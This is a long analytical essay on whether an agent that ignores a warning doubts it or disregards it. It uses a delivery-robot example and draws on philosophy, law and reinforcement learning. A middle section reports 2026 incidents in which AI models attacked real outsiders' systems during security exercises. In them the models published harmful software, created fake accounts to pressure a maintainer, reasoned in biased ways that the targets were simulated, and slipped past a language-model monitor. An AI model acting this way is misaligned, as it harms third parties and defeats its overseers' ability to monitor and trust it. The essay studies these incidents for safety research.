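Their models assumed that the figure knew the layout of the maze. That was reasonable for the experiment but would be a mistake for the delivery robot. If an observer's model doesn't allow for an agent being wrong about its surroundings, the observer can attribute odd behaviour only to an odd goal or random error. A robot that repeatedly drives off a staircase while its alarm sounds then seems to want to fall.

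The later study by Baker and colleagues, with the student and the food trucks, added beliefs to the model:

probability of a goal and a belief, given the path ∝ probability of the path, given both × probability of both beforehand

Viewers could infer the student's expectations from his detour, which would have made no sense if he had already known which truck was round the corner. The delivery robot's path gives observers no such evidence, because it would also drive straight on if it believed the alarm but had no reason to care.

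The same difficulty arises with the donut shop customer in the experiment by Evans and colleagues, because he may not have known about the nearer branch. The researchers built programs that could also account for false beliefs when inferring what someone wants. Such a program can include the robot's doubt as a possible explanation, but it needs other evidence to rate that explanation as more likely.

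Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, described earlier, shows that the robot's behavior leaves its goals uncertain as well as its beliefs. Besides the agent with the opposite goal that always chooses the worst action, two other explanations fit every move the delivery robot will ever make. Its only goal could be to do whatever it does in each situation, or it could have no goal and follow a fixed rule. Both explanations seem suspect because they could fit any behavior, but they are also short to state. To exclude them, an observer has to make an assumption about the robot, for example that it is fairly good at getting what it wants.

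People constantly make assumptions about what others can perceive and what they want, and rarely notice because they mostly share these assumptions. Nearly everyone assumes that a person at the top of a staircase can see it and would prefer not to fall, so if that person walks straight ahead, an observer has some reason to suspect intent. These assumptions have much less support for a machine that detects the stairs only through a single unreliable alarm and whose penalty for falling is a number someone chose.

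### Is it a mistake to talk about what a robot believes?

So far the argument has treated "the robot believed the alarm was false" as a claim that could be right or wrong. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought machines like this could have beliefs, in which case "it doubted the alarm" need not be as fanciful as "it wanted to die". In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. He called this the *intentional stance*. If it reliably predicts a system's behaviour, then on Dennett's view the system really does have beliefs and goals, in the only sense that matters. He applied it to chess computers and, in a very limited way, even to thermostats.

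On this view, the robot acted reasonably on a false belief when it drove towards the stairs. It had received thousands of false alarms, so it ought to have believed that this one was probably false too, and it drove on because it wanted to deliver its parcel. An observer who described the robot this way beforehand would have predicted its behaviour correctly.

But the intentional stance does not justify every explanation based on beliefs and goals. A robot that wanted to fall would turn towards staircases even when no parcel required it, and the delivery robot does not. The suicide explanation therefore predicts the robot's behaviour badly, and Dennett would have rejected it. Choosing between the indifferent robot and the doubting robot is harder, because both would act the same way at this alarm. Dennett held that if two descriptions made the same predictions in every possible situation,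 there would be no deeper fact about which was correct. These two make different predictions in other situations, so his view gives an observer a reason to examine those situations.

In a comment on jbkjr's essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that even if attributing goals to a system has predicted its behaviour in every situation so far, this doesn't explain why it should keep working in new ones. Shah was concerned with predictions about catastrophes that have never happened, but the objection also applies to a delivery robot whose sensor has been repaired so that half of its alarms are now true. An agent that disliked falling and had just fallen ten times after an alarm should start stopping at alarms. A robot with a frozen policy keeps driving. Someone using the intentional stance would wrongly expect the robot to stop, while someone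 who knew that the policy was frozen would correctly expect it to drive on.

jbkjr replied that an observer can insist on a description that also works in new situations, but agreed that finding one takes further assumptions about how the system works inside. For the frozen robot, the useful description would be something like "it acts on what was true in training". That still mentions something like a belief, but one that no new evidence can change.

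### Intention without planning

Ashton and Franklin (2025) go further in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, and argue that even very simple trained agents can have intentions. They discuss *model-free* agents, which learn by trial and error which actions to choose but have no model of their consequences. The delivery robot that learned by Q-learning is one of these, because it compares its value estimates without predicting a fall or a late parcel.

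Ashton and Franklin compare the robot's behavior to *System 1*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking, as opposed to the slow, deliberate thinking of *System 2*. People do many things out of habit that still count as intentional, such as braking at a red light while thinking about dinner. Ashton and Franklin warn that psychologists dispute whether the mind has two such systems, so the comparison doesn't give scientific support for describing the robot this way.

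Ashton and Franklin take their definition of intent from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. On his account, someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a reward can stand in for wanting. They also suggest that if training made an action more likely because the action tended to bring about the rewarded result, this can stand in for believing and for acting on the belief. They admit that this may be "stretching belief too far".

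By this definition, the delivery robot intended to deliver its parcel when it drove on. The reward favours prompt delivery, and driving on became more likely in training because it led to prompt delivery. The robot did not intend to fall, because falling carries a penalty and was not what made driving on more likely.

Duff also offers a test based on failure, which leads to the same result. An agent intends an effect if it would consider its action a failure without that effect. If the robot had driven on and the floor had been solid, its action would not have failed. Ashton and Franklin propose a version of this test for agents with value estimates, based on disappointment. Both the doubting and the indifferent robot forecast a loss of 0.56 from driving on. A safe crossing loses nothing, which is slightly better than forecast, so neither robot would be disappointed by not falling. A fall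 would be 0.03 worse than forecast for the indifferent robot and 29.4 worse for the doubting one, but someone watching from the bottom of the stairs can't see either number.

A fall would be different if the robot needed it to reach its goal. Ashton and Franklin hold that an agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means. Their example is a recommender system that maximises the time people spend on a website. If it can only do this by changing what its users like, it might intend that change. By the same reasoning, a robot that had learned to fall down the stairs because that was the fastest way to the ground floor would intend to fall.

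Ashton and Franklin base their argument from habit on the work of the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who holds that a habitual action is intentional only if the person had a conscious intention when it began or had consciously formed a relevant one earlier. The driver once consciously learned to stop at red lights, but the robot never consciously decided anything, so Schlosser's argument does not apply to it. That leaves the claim that a reward function can play the part of a desire, and the designers chose that function.

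Ashton and Franklin partly accept this. They conclude that a model-free agent may count as having intentions only when it is considered together with the environment that trained it. An observer who wanted to know what the robot was doing at the top of the stairs would have to look at the polished floors where it learned to drive, which a recording of the fall doesn't show.

Neither account requires the robot to be conscious. Cuthbertson writes that a robot would have to be sentient to kill itself deliberately, which may be true of suicide as people usually understand it. But whether the robot was sentient is a separate question from whether it relied on its alarm.

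### What the law needs from "intent"

Courts have to decide what someone intended without access to anyone's mind. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent is a tool for deciding who is responsible, and has never simply been a report on inner mental states. Courts routinely infer it from conduct and circumstances. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm later said he had been joking. The court held him to it because his words and behaviour had reasonably conveyed that he was serious.

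American criminal law often grades blame, from most to least serious, by a scale in the Model Penal Code, a widely used template for state laws. A person who drove the delivery robot off the staircase by remote control would have acted with purpose if they meant it to fall, with knowledge if they were practically certain it would, recklessly if they consciously ignored a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if they failed to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. A driver who honestly put the chance of a drop at 1.9% would have acted with neither purpose nor knowledge. Whether they were reckless would depend largely on how much harm a fall could do.

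Gervais and Nay want the law to attribute an AI system's conduct to the people or companies behind it, much as it attributes an employee's conduct to an employer, rather than put the system itself on trial. If a company set the robot's penalty for a fall at 30 while knowing that the harm to people was closer to 1,000, a court could ask whether the company was reckless without deciding whether the robot believed anything.

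Ashton and Franklin object to asking only whether someone was careless, and not whether a machine had intent, since some acts are wrong only because of the intent behind them. Fraud requires an intent to deceive, and competition law often forbids conduct meant to drive a rival out of business. A court that refused to find intent in an algorithm could not enforce those laws against conduct that no human had specifically planned.

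But inferring intent from conduct again raises the problem of the indifferent robot and the doubting robot. Ashton and Franklin note that the law trusts juries to judge intent partly because jurors and defendants are supposed to share a common understanding of the world. A juror can imagine standing at the top of a staircase while an alarm sounds, but that is a poor guide to the intent of a robot that has heard the same alarm 5,000 times and found a drop fewer than 100 of those times.

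## How can discounting be told apart from deliberate disregard?

A recording of the robot driving past its alarm is equally consistent with discounting and deliberate disregard. To tell them apart, an investigator has to make a change that would affect the robot's behavior differently in each case, then watch what the robot does.

### Tests that separate the explanations

Suppose a caretaker whose messages have always been right radios that there are stairs ahead, and both robots now put the chance of a drop at 99%. The doubting robot's penalty for a fall is 30, so its expected loss from driving on is 29.7, and it stops. The indifferent robot's penalty is 0.59, so its expected loss is 0.58, and it drives on.

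Raising the penalty for a fall can also distinguish the two robots, but doubling both penalties would not, because each robot's expected loss from driving on would then be 1.12 and both would stop. If the investigator instead adds 10 to each penalty, the doubting robot's expected loss is only 0.75, so it drives on, while the indifferent robot's is about 10, so it stops. This test works only if the robots read the penalty as an input. A robot that has only value estimates would have to be retrained, and what it has learned about the alarm could change in the process.

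The table gives these and four other tests, with what each explanation of the robot's behaviour predicts.

| Test | The alarm never reached the policy | Discounting | Deliberate disregard | Biased reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same fact through a trusted channel | Stops | Stops | Drives on | Finds a reason to doubt the message, unless it leaves no room for one |
| Add a fixed amount to the penalty for a fall | Drives on | Drives on until the penalty reaches about 54 | Stops after a small increase | Hard to predict |
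| Train a twin from scratch with a reliable alarm | Twin drives on if it has the same fault | Twin stops | Twin drives on | Twin stops when that is easy and finds excuses when it means failing |
| Repair the alarm and keep watching | Drives on | Begins to stop, if it is still learning | Drives on | Explains the true alarms away |
| Read the agent's internal estimate of the hazard | Same as in silence | Low | High | Low in its written reasoning, possibly higher elsewhere |
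| Show the evidence to a copy with no task under way | Copy's estimate is higher | Copy's estimate is equally low | Copy's estimate is equally high | Copy's estimate is higher |

One test is rarely enough to show why a robot ignores a warning. The caretaker's message would stop both a doubting robot and one with a loose cable, so telling them apart requires a log of what reached the policy. After a repair, a doubting robot with a frozen policy keeps driving, just as an indifferent one would. The repair test should also be run in a simulator because it can cause damage. The robot that counts its alarms fell about 15 times before it adjusted.

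Reading the internal estimate works only if the agent has one. The simple Q-learning robot stores a single value for driving on, and −0.56 is the right value for both the doubting robot and the indifferent robot, so that value can't distinguish them. A copy shares the original's training but not the events of the current run. If the original learned to doubt the alarm during that run, as a recurrent network can, the copy will doubt it less because it lacks that experience, and the difference is not evidence of deliberate disregard.

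### Would the best policy react at all?

Before testing an agent, it helps to know whether an ideal agent in its position would react to the signal. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) formally answered this question in *Agent Incentives* using *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows show what affects what and separate symbols mark chance events, the agent's decision and its reward. An arrow into the decision shows what the agent observes before it chooses.

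The delivery robot's diagram is small. A drop affects whether the alarm sounds, the alarm feeds into the robot's decision, and the drop and the decision together determine the reward:

drop → alarm → decision → reward, and drop → reward

A policy *responds* to a variable if changing that variable would, in at least some circumstances, change the decision. The variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it. With a penalty of 1,000, the alarm has a response incentive because the best policy stops when it sounds and drives on when it doesn't. The drop has one too, because it affects the decision through the alarm. With a penalty of 30, neither has a response incentive because the best policy always drives on.

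Everitt and colleagues also proved a rule for reading possible response incentives off the diagram without knowing any of the numbers. The first step is to remove every arrow into the decision that carries no useful information, given everything else the agent observes. Some choice of numbers then gives a variable a response incentive if and only if a path of arrows still leads from it to the decision. The arrow from the robot's alarm stays. If the robot could observe the drop directly, the alarm would provide no further useful information, so its arrow would be removed, and an optimal robot would have no need to react to the alarm, whatever the penalty.

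Neither the doubting robot nor the indifferent robot has a response incentive on the old alarm, so watching them ignore it can't tell them apart. The best experiments look for a change that affects only one of them, such as a notice that a technician has repaired the sensor. The notice raises the doubting robot's posterior after an alarm from 1.9% to 49%, far above its stopping threshold of 3.3%, so the notice has a response incentive. No notice can have one for the indifferent robot, because it loses more by stopping than by falling, even when the fall is certain.

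The definition covers only optimal policies, and trained policies often aren't optimal. A robot that never saw a repair notice in training may ignore one even though the best policy would use it. If an agent doesn't react when an ideal agent with the goals we assume it has would, its training was incomplete, its reasoning is faulty, or its goals differ from the ones we assumed.

### Models that treated the real internet as a simulation

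Language models that carry out long tasks are harder to test than the robot. A series of accidents in 2026 led to the most detailed attempt so far. The AI company Anthropic runs security exercises in which its Claude models must find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. In some exercises, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open, and models attacked systems belonging to real third parties. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such incidents, each with a different model, and examines three in depth.

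The warning in these cases was evidence that the exercise had reached the outside world. The models wrote out their reasoning before acting, so they could explain this evidence away. In July, Anthropic reported that the models had apparently attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the simulation, which their reasoning often said. That would make them like the doubting robot. In September, the company withdrew this claim as too strong to make "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and to recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing the task even if that might do harm.

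In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public library, and other people's computers installed it. Researchers showed each output from the model's tools, by itself, to a separate copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to come from a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as a sign of the real internet for only three actions, or about 1% of the total. For 72% of its actions, it described the outputs as part of a simulation, and for the other 27% it did not address whether they were real.

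The gap between 79% and 1% exists partly because the researchers asked the copies directly, while nobody had asked the original. Neither this nor a lack of ability can explain the 72%. If training had taught Mythos 5 to dismiss such signs everywhere, the copies should have dismissed them too. But some extra doubt was reasonable for the original, because it had information the copies lacked. Its instructions ruled out internet access, and the exercise had begun in an environment that really was simulated.

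The way the doubt changed is much harder to justify. Anthropic paused the record of the incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the upload, the model acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. The rate then stayed near 60% for a while and fell to about 15% by the 250th action. It was close to zero when the model published the software more than a thousand actions later, even though evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating the whole time.

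When the model did acknowledge some chance of harm, such as 10%, the researchers asked why it was going ahead. In 56% of these cases, it took this back and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its plans in only 7%. In one exchange, it first gave a 5% chance that the target was real, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

The doubting robot chooses its action based on its estimate, but here the estimate seems to have changed to suit the action, as we would expect from biased reasoning. The original 5% could well have justified stopping, since it is above the stopping threshold if harming outsiders is more than 20 times as bad as failing an exercise.

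### More evidence, same actions

Anthropic also restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident after editing what it had just seen. When Anthropic added signs of a real system just before the model committed to the upload, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. In one replay it wrote that the target was either real or a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

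This result does not establish deliberate disregard, though it appears to. The 88% is a share of replays, not a probability that the model assigned, and a replay counts whether the model's estimate was 5% or 95%. An agent that discounted the new evidence would also carry on if that evidence raised its estimate but left it below the threshold.

Another edit gave the model a much stronger signal, a line stating that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica. Mythos 5 then never continued with the original upload, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. An agent that gave no weight to outsiders would have carried on. Together, the two results suggest that the model stops when a risk is nearly certain but gives little weight to a moderate one, which reflects some indifference as well as doubt.

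Anthropic then tried reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch. When the reminder came immediately before the next action, the model stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own work came in between, and in 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder it never stopped. The permitted scope didn't change during those turns, so neither doubt about the evidence nor steady indifference explains why the reminder became less effective. The researchers call this a momentum effect, in which the model continues a course of action because it has already started it, and they suspect that it also distorted how the model interpreted new evidence.

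Some of the bad behaviour in a replay may come from the earlier part of the transcript rather than from the evidence the researchers edited. A replay begins with a transcript in which the model has already spent a long time on its chosen course, and a language model tends to continue in the manner of the text before it. The momentum effect could be an example of this.

### Two models with different problems

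The second model, an internal research model roughly as capable as Mythos 5, spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. According to Anthropic, separate copies judged 66% of the evidence from this period to be signs of a real system, while the model had put only 31% in that category in its own reasoning. When researchers replayed the period, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

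Later the model recognised the name of a real company among its targets and stopped. That may have been luck, because it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that point. The researchers then forced its reasoning to begin in different ways. The model backed off every time when the opening stated that the target was real, in 14% of replays when the opening was neutral, and never when the opening stated that the internet was simulated.

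Putting a statement directly into an agent's reasoning is an extreme form of the trusted channel. An indifferent agent would have accepted that the target was real and continued, so this result counts strongly against indifference. It fits doubt, because the model's conclusion about the target determined what it did. But the doubt came from a biased reading of the evidence, so the model resembles a robot that acts on its own estimate of a drop but calculates it badly. However, a model whose reasoning has to start with "this is real" may be mostly keeping its text consistent.

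In another replay, Anthropic showed the research model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. The model interpreted it correctly and attacked none of the real targets, but it always looked for other targets that might be simulated. When its instructions let it abandon the exercise without penalty, it did so in every replay from the point where its original target had gone offline. It seems to have been looking for any interpretation of the evidence that would let it finish, and it no longer needed one once it was allowed to give up.

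Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, wrote that the company's website was real, and attacked the site. A domain record showing that the business was several years old made little difference. The model acted against the site in 69% of replays without the record and 67% with it. A tester who ran no further tests would have concluded that Opus 4.7 was indifferent to harming real companies.

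But the model had assumed that the company had agreed to take part. When Anthropic added a banner to the site stating that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%, and nearly all the remaining cases involved reading data rather than changing it. A note from the operator prohibiting access brought the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 accepted that the target was real, and only 1.5% of replays included any doubt about permission in its reasoning. The trusted-channel test is useful only if the message concerns the fact on which the agent's decision depends.

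### Asking the model and looking inside it

A language model's answers about its beliefs depend heavily on the question. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary follow-up question, and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. Opus 4.7 said 75% of the time that it was authorised to enter the company's system. When Anthropic then asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it was not authorised.

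These answers don't establish what either model believed while it was working. A pointed question can make a model consider something it hadn't considered, and it may also suggest the answer the questioner wants. But the contradictions show that at least some of the answers were not accurate reports of a settled belief.

Anthropic also tried to read the models' beliefs from their internal activity. One tool, the *natural language autoencoder*, translates this activity into a paragraph of text. Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly mentioned a simulation at 234 actions. At 44 of these, the tool's text indicated that something was real, although the model had written nothing like that. A second tool, the *template lens*, measures how closely the activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, it detected words of uncertainty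 such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

If these readings are right, Mythos 5 had doubts that it did not write down, which would fit biased reasoning better than honest discounting. But the autoencoder can produce false descriptions, the lens scores only single words, and the difference between 11.6% and 8.2% is small. The autoencoder also described some of the model's answers as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic points out that this may just describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation. The company regards the results as weak evidence. An engineer who reads 1.9% in the delivery robot's log has much stronger evidence.

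Biased reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. Anthropic ran one of its language-model monitors on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### Did training in simulations teach the models to doubt?

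Models like these do much of their training in simulated environments, so they might have learned to discount signs that an environment is real, just as the delivery robot learned to discount its alarm. With the drop sensor's numbers, 1 environment in 1,000 would be real, and a certain sign would be 19 times as likely to appear in a real environment as in a simulated one. After one such sign, the chance that the environment is real would be only 1.9%, so the model would be right to doubt that it is.

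More signs of reality should raise the probability that the situation is real. If the signs are independent, two raise it to 27%, three to 87% and four to 99%. They may not be independent, because a sufficiently good replica would produce all of them, which is the explanation the research model settled on. But Mythos 5 became more certain that it was in a simulation as the signs of reality accumulated, and learned discounting of this kind gives an agent no reason to do that.

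The copies are further evidence against the simplest form of the hypothesis, because they had the same training as the originals and still judged most of the evidence to be real. But training could have taught a narrower habit, such as doubting signs of reality only in the middle of a task that looks like an exercise. A copy looking at one output by itself would not show that habit.

Anthropic searched its training records for causes and found mild forms of biased reasoning, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed. For Mythos 5, these appeared in 3.4% of episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training, and none of the five models examined showed a clear increase. This reasoning should have become more common if training had been rewarding it.

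The researchers also looked for episodes in which a model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that its environment was simulated. About 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes fitted that description, mostly tasks on imitation websites where a flaw had removed the intended solution. In one, the model used a colleague's credit card without clear permission, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. Within the related groups of tasks, the rate of such excuses fell from about 0.65% to 0.14% as Mythos 5 trained. The newer Claude Opus 5 made them slightly more often late in training, at 0.21%, but scored much better than Mythos 5 on a later test of biased reasoning.

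These figures make it unlikely that training steadily strengthened the excuse, but they don't measure learned discounting directly. The websites in those episodes were simulated, so the model was right about that but wrong to conclude that anything was therefore permitted. Millions of other episodes could have taught it to expect simulations without it using that expectation as an excuse, and the search would not have counted them. Anthropic suspects that its models may tend to conclude that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

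Training a twin of Mythos 5 mostly in real environments would be a direct test, but nobody seems to have tried it. The closest available comparison is between the finished Mythos 5 and a version that began from the same point midway through training but received more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. In some of these, for example, the task was impossible and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the shared starting point averaged about 5.2, the version with more of these tasks ended at about 2.8, and the finished Mythos 5 ended at about 4.1.

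This comparison varied how training treated giving up, but not how often the environment was real. It therefore supports an explanation based on pressure to finish tasks, but does not rule out learned discounting. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. It found no single cause of the biased reasoning.

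### Replays by the UK AI Security Institute

Mythos 5 also caused most of the trouble in a separate incident in July 2026, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. This time the testers had deliberately left internet access on. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, stated that the institute could not yet be certain when the model understood that its actions were real.

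The institute's researchers later tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They took the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 would have been relying on just before it submitted the code, and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue, using simulated tools to prevent harm.

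After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Five of the six other models compared also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that doing so would harm real people.

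This finding looks more like deliberate disregard than any of the others, but a model's answer to a separate question doesn't establish what it was treating as true while it worked. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. In many of the other runs, the model may never have considered it. The result also depends on how the question is worded. When Järviniemi and colleagues simply asked whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in only three models.

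The evidence for biased reasoning is more specific. The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each model used them. In one, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers use such assistants too, so the file is about equally likely either way and should not change the odds. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than any other model, including less capable ones, and every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

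Järviniemi and colleagues take this one-sidedness as a sign of motivated reasoning, probably driven by the aim of finishing the task. But even an honestly mistaken model would show some of it, because the maintainer was real and there were few good arguments to the contrary. The comparison with less capable models is stronger evidence because it makes simple incompetence an unlikely explanation.

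Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October alongside the institute's own analysis, counts unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 runs with Mythos 5. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, summarised the behaviour as "severe overreach and dishonesty". The fake accounts were dishonest towards the maintainer, but a model can deceive people whether or not it has reasoned itself into a false belief about them. Anthropic and the institute have shared records with METR, an independent evaluator, which doesn't seem to have published its findings yet.

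Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises to find out how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 1% for Claude Opus 5 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. When Mythos 5 held back, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5's was mostly about an attack being harmful or outside the task. An agent that stops only because it can't get through is not responding to the warning, so Mythos 5's restraint in the remaining runs is little evidence that it heeded the warning.

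The newer Claude models' better results are also hard to interpret, because the models may have held back when they suspected a test. Their reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether they behave as their developers intend, far more often than Mythos 5's, which did so in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra poses the reverse problem, since it correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results. Anthropic had the same difficulty in its own simulated exercises, where every model that did severe harm had first concluded that at least part of the situation was fake.

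Some of this behaviour would be excusable if the model correctly believed that nobody real was involved, but Mythos 5 wrote much the same about a real maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat harmful actions as important evidence of a problem even when the model writes in its reasoning that it is in a simulation.

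## How can an agent be kept responsive to a warning it has reason to doubt?

When its alarm sounds, the delivery robot can slow down and look before deciding whether to stop or drive on. Suppose looking always shows whether there is a drop, but the delay loses the robot 0.1. If the robot looks after every alarm and stops only when it finds a drop, it loses 0.1 + 0.019 × 1, or about 0.12, per alarm.

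| Response to an alarm | Average loss if a fall costs 30 | Average loss if a fall costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.56 | 18.7 |
| Stop | 1 | 1 |
| Look, and stop if there is a drop | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| The same, but the look misses 1 drop in 10 | 0.17 | 2.0 |

Looking also makes a reliability shift much less dangerous. With a penalty of 30, a perfect look is the best response whenever the posterior is between 0.34% and 90%. The posterior is 1.9% with the original sensor, 16% in the building with more drops and 49% after the repair, so a robot whose policy was frozen would be right to keep looking in all three cases. Looking would also be right if the designers had set the penalty at 30 when it should have been 1,000, because the higher penalty only lowers the bottom of the range to 0.01%.

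A robot that looks for the hazard when an alarm sounds finds out safely every time whether the alarm was true, unlike one that turns back or drives on. If the robot keeps count, it will see the share of true alarms jump after the alarm is repaired.

### When looking is expensive, slow or unreliable

With a penalty of 30, looking after an alarm from the original sensor is worthwhile only if it lowers the reward by less than about 0.54. If it lowers the reward by 0.6, the robot does slightly better to drive on, but then it goes back to learning from falls. It could still look after one alarm in 20, chosen at random, which would raise its average loss by only 0.003 per alarm. After a repair, the robot would find a drop on about half of those looks.

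Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, study agents that decide at each step whether to measure the true state before acting. They distinguish two benefits of measuring: the agent learns how its surroundings work, and it chooses better at that moment. The second benefit can last even after the agent has finished learning how its surroundings work. For example, a robot can know exactly how often its alarm is right without knowing whether the current alarm is.

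Measuring can also have harmful effects that appear later. One of their examples is a health app that surveys users about their mood. The surveys help the app choose when to send encouragement, but they may eventually make people stop responding. Another is a robot whose sensors drain its battery and shorten its range. If the delivery robot's reward counted only the seconds each look takes, the robot would look too often and might run out of power before its last delivery.

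The robot must also finish checking before it reaches the edge, so it has to slow down first. The Uber car in Tempe spent one second checking for a false alarm while still travelling at more than 40 mph.

The last row of the table shows the effect of imperfect looks. If the robot misses one drop in ten when it looks, looking is still the best response with a penalty of 30, but it is twice as bad as stopping with a penalty of 1,000. At the higher penalty, looking would be worthwhile only if it caught more than 95% of the drops that set off the alarm. A camera might catch that many in a lit corridor but none in a dark one.

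### Getting more out of the alarm

Many sensors measure something continuous, such as the strength of a reflection, but an alarm that is either on or off shows only whether the measurement has crossed a fixed threshold. In 1988 the psychologist Robert Sorkin and colleagues proposed *likelihood alarms*, which indicate how probable the hazard is.

Suppose the drop sensor had two levels of alarm. The strong alarm sounds at 60% of drops and 0.5% of safe approaches, and the weak one sounds at another 35% of drops and 4.5% of safe approaches. Together they have the same hit rate and false alarm rate as before, but a strong alarm now means a 10.7% chance of a drop and a weak one only 0.8%. With a penalty of 30, the robot should stop at strong alarms and ignore weak ones. Its total loss over 100,000 approaches falls from 3,000 to about 1,760, even though the sensor detects no more drops than before.

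The stated probabilities would be wrong in a building with more drops. A safer design has the sensor report the strength of its evidence and the robot combine that with the local base rate of drops. A strong alarm is 120 times as likely at a drop as on safe floor, and a weak one is about 8 times as likely.

The drop sensor could regularly test itself by measuring a built-in surface at a known distance. A wrong reading would reveal some internal faults, but a sensor that passes can still report a drop over a polished floor. The robot's policy also needs the test result as an input, and enough training to learn what it means.

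### Cross-checking with a second source

If the robot has only one source of information about something, it may be unable to discover that the source is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* proves a strong version of this for rewards, which, like alarms, are signals that can be false.

The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image in which the true rewards are reversed, but the reward channel is corrupted so that the agent sees the same rewards in both. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and whatever true reward it gains in one it loses in the other. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, then every agent's worst-case shortfall, compared with an agent that knows the true rewards, is at least half as large as the worst shortfall any agent could have.

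A household robot's reward sensor might short-circuit in the shower and report the maximum reward. The robot could suspect the shower and bake cakes instead, but it can't rule out that the reward for cakes is the false one. Limiting how many places have corrupted rewards doesn't solve this by itself. Even an agent that treats its rewards only as evidence about the true reward can settle in a corrupted place, because it can learn about each place only while it is there.

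The remedy is *decoupled* feedback, in which the agent gets reports about places other than the one it is in. If reports from at most q places are corrupted, the agent can learn a place's true reward from a single report that comes from somewhere known to be trustworthy, or from the reports of more than 2q places, because the correct reports will then outnumber the false ones. If at most one place is corrupted, reports from three places are enough. Two are enough if they agree, but if they disagree, the agent can't tell which is false.

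People can supply such reports. A supervisor might carefully evaluate a recording of the shower once the robot is back in the laboratory. Watching what a person does is less reliable, because a person's actions mostly reveal the value of the places they can reach from where they are.

The drop sensor has the same weakness as the shower robot's reward, since it reports on a piece of floor only when the robot is about to cross it. A camera on the wall or another robot across the corridor could also report on that floor. The guarantee still depends on the limit on corrupted reports, a limit that would not hold if a power cut darkened the corridor and no camera could see the floor.

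If no second source is available, the agent can choose at random among many highly rated options rather than always taking the top one, whose rating may be due only to a fault. In a simplified setting with plenty of good options, this limits the average loss to about 6% of the maximum reward if at most 0.1% of places are corrupted.

### Forgetting old evidence

A robot that keeps learning can detect a repair sooner if it discards old alarms. If staff record whether every alarm was true, including those at which the robot stopped, the robot could estimate the posterior from only the most recent alarms, using the same formula as before.

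| Alarms remembered | Needless stops with the old sensor | True alarms needed to notice the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 61% of alarms | 1 |
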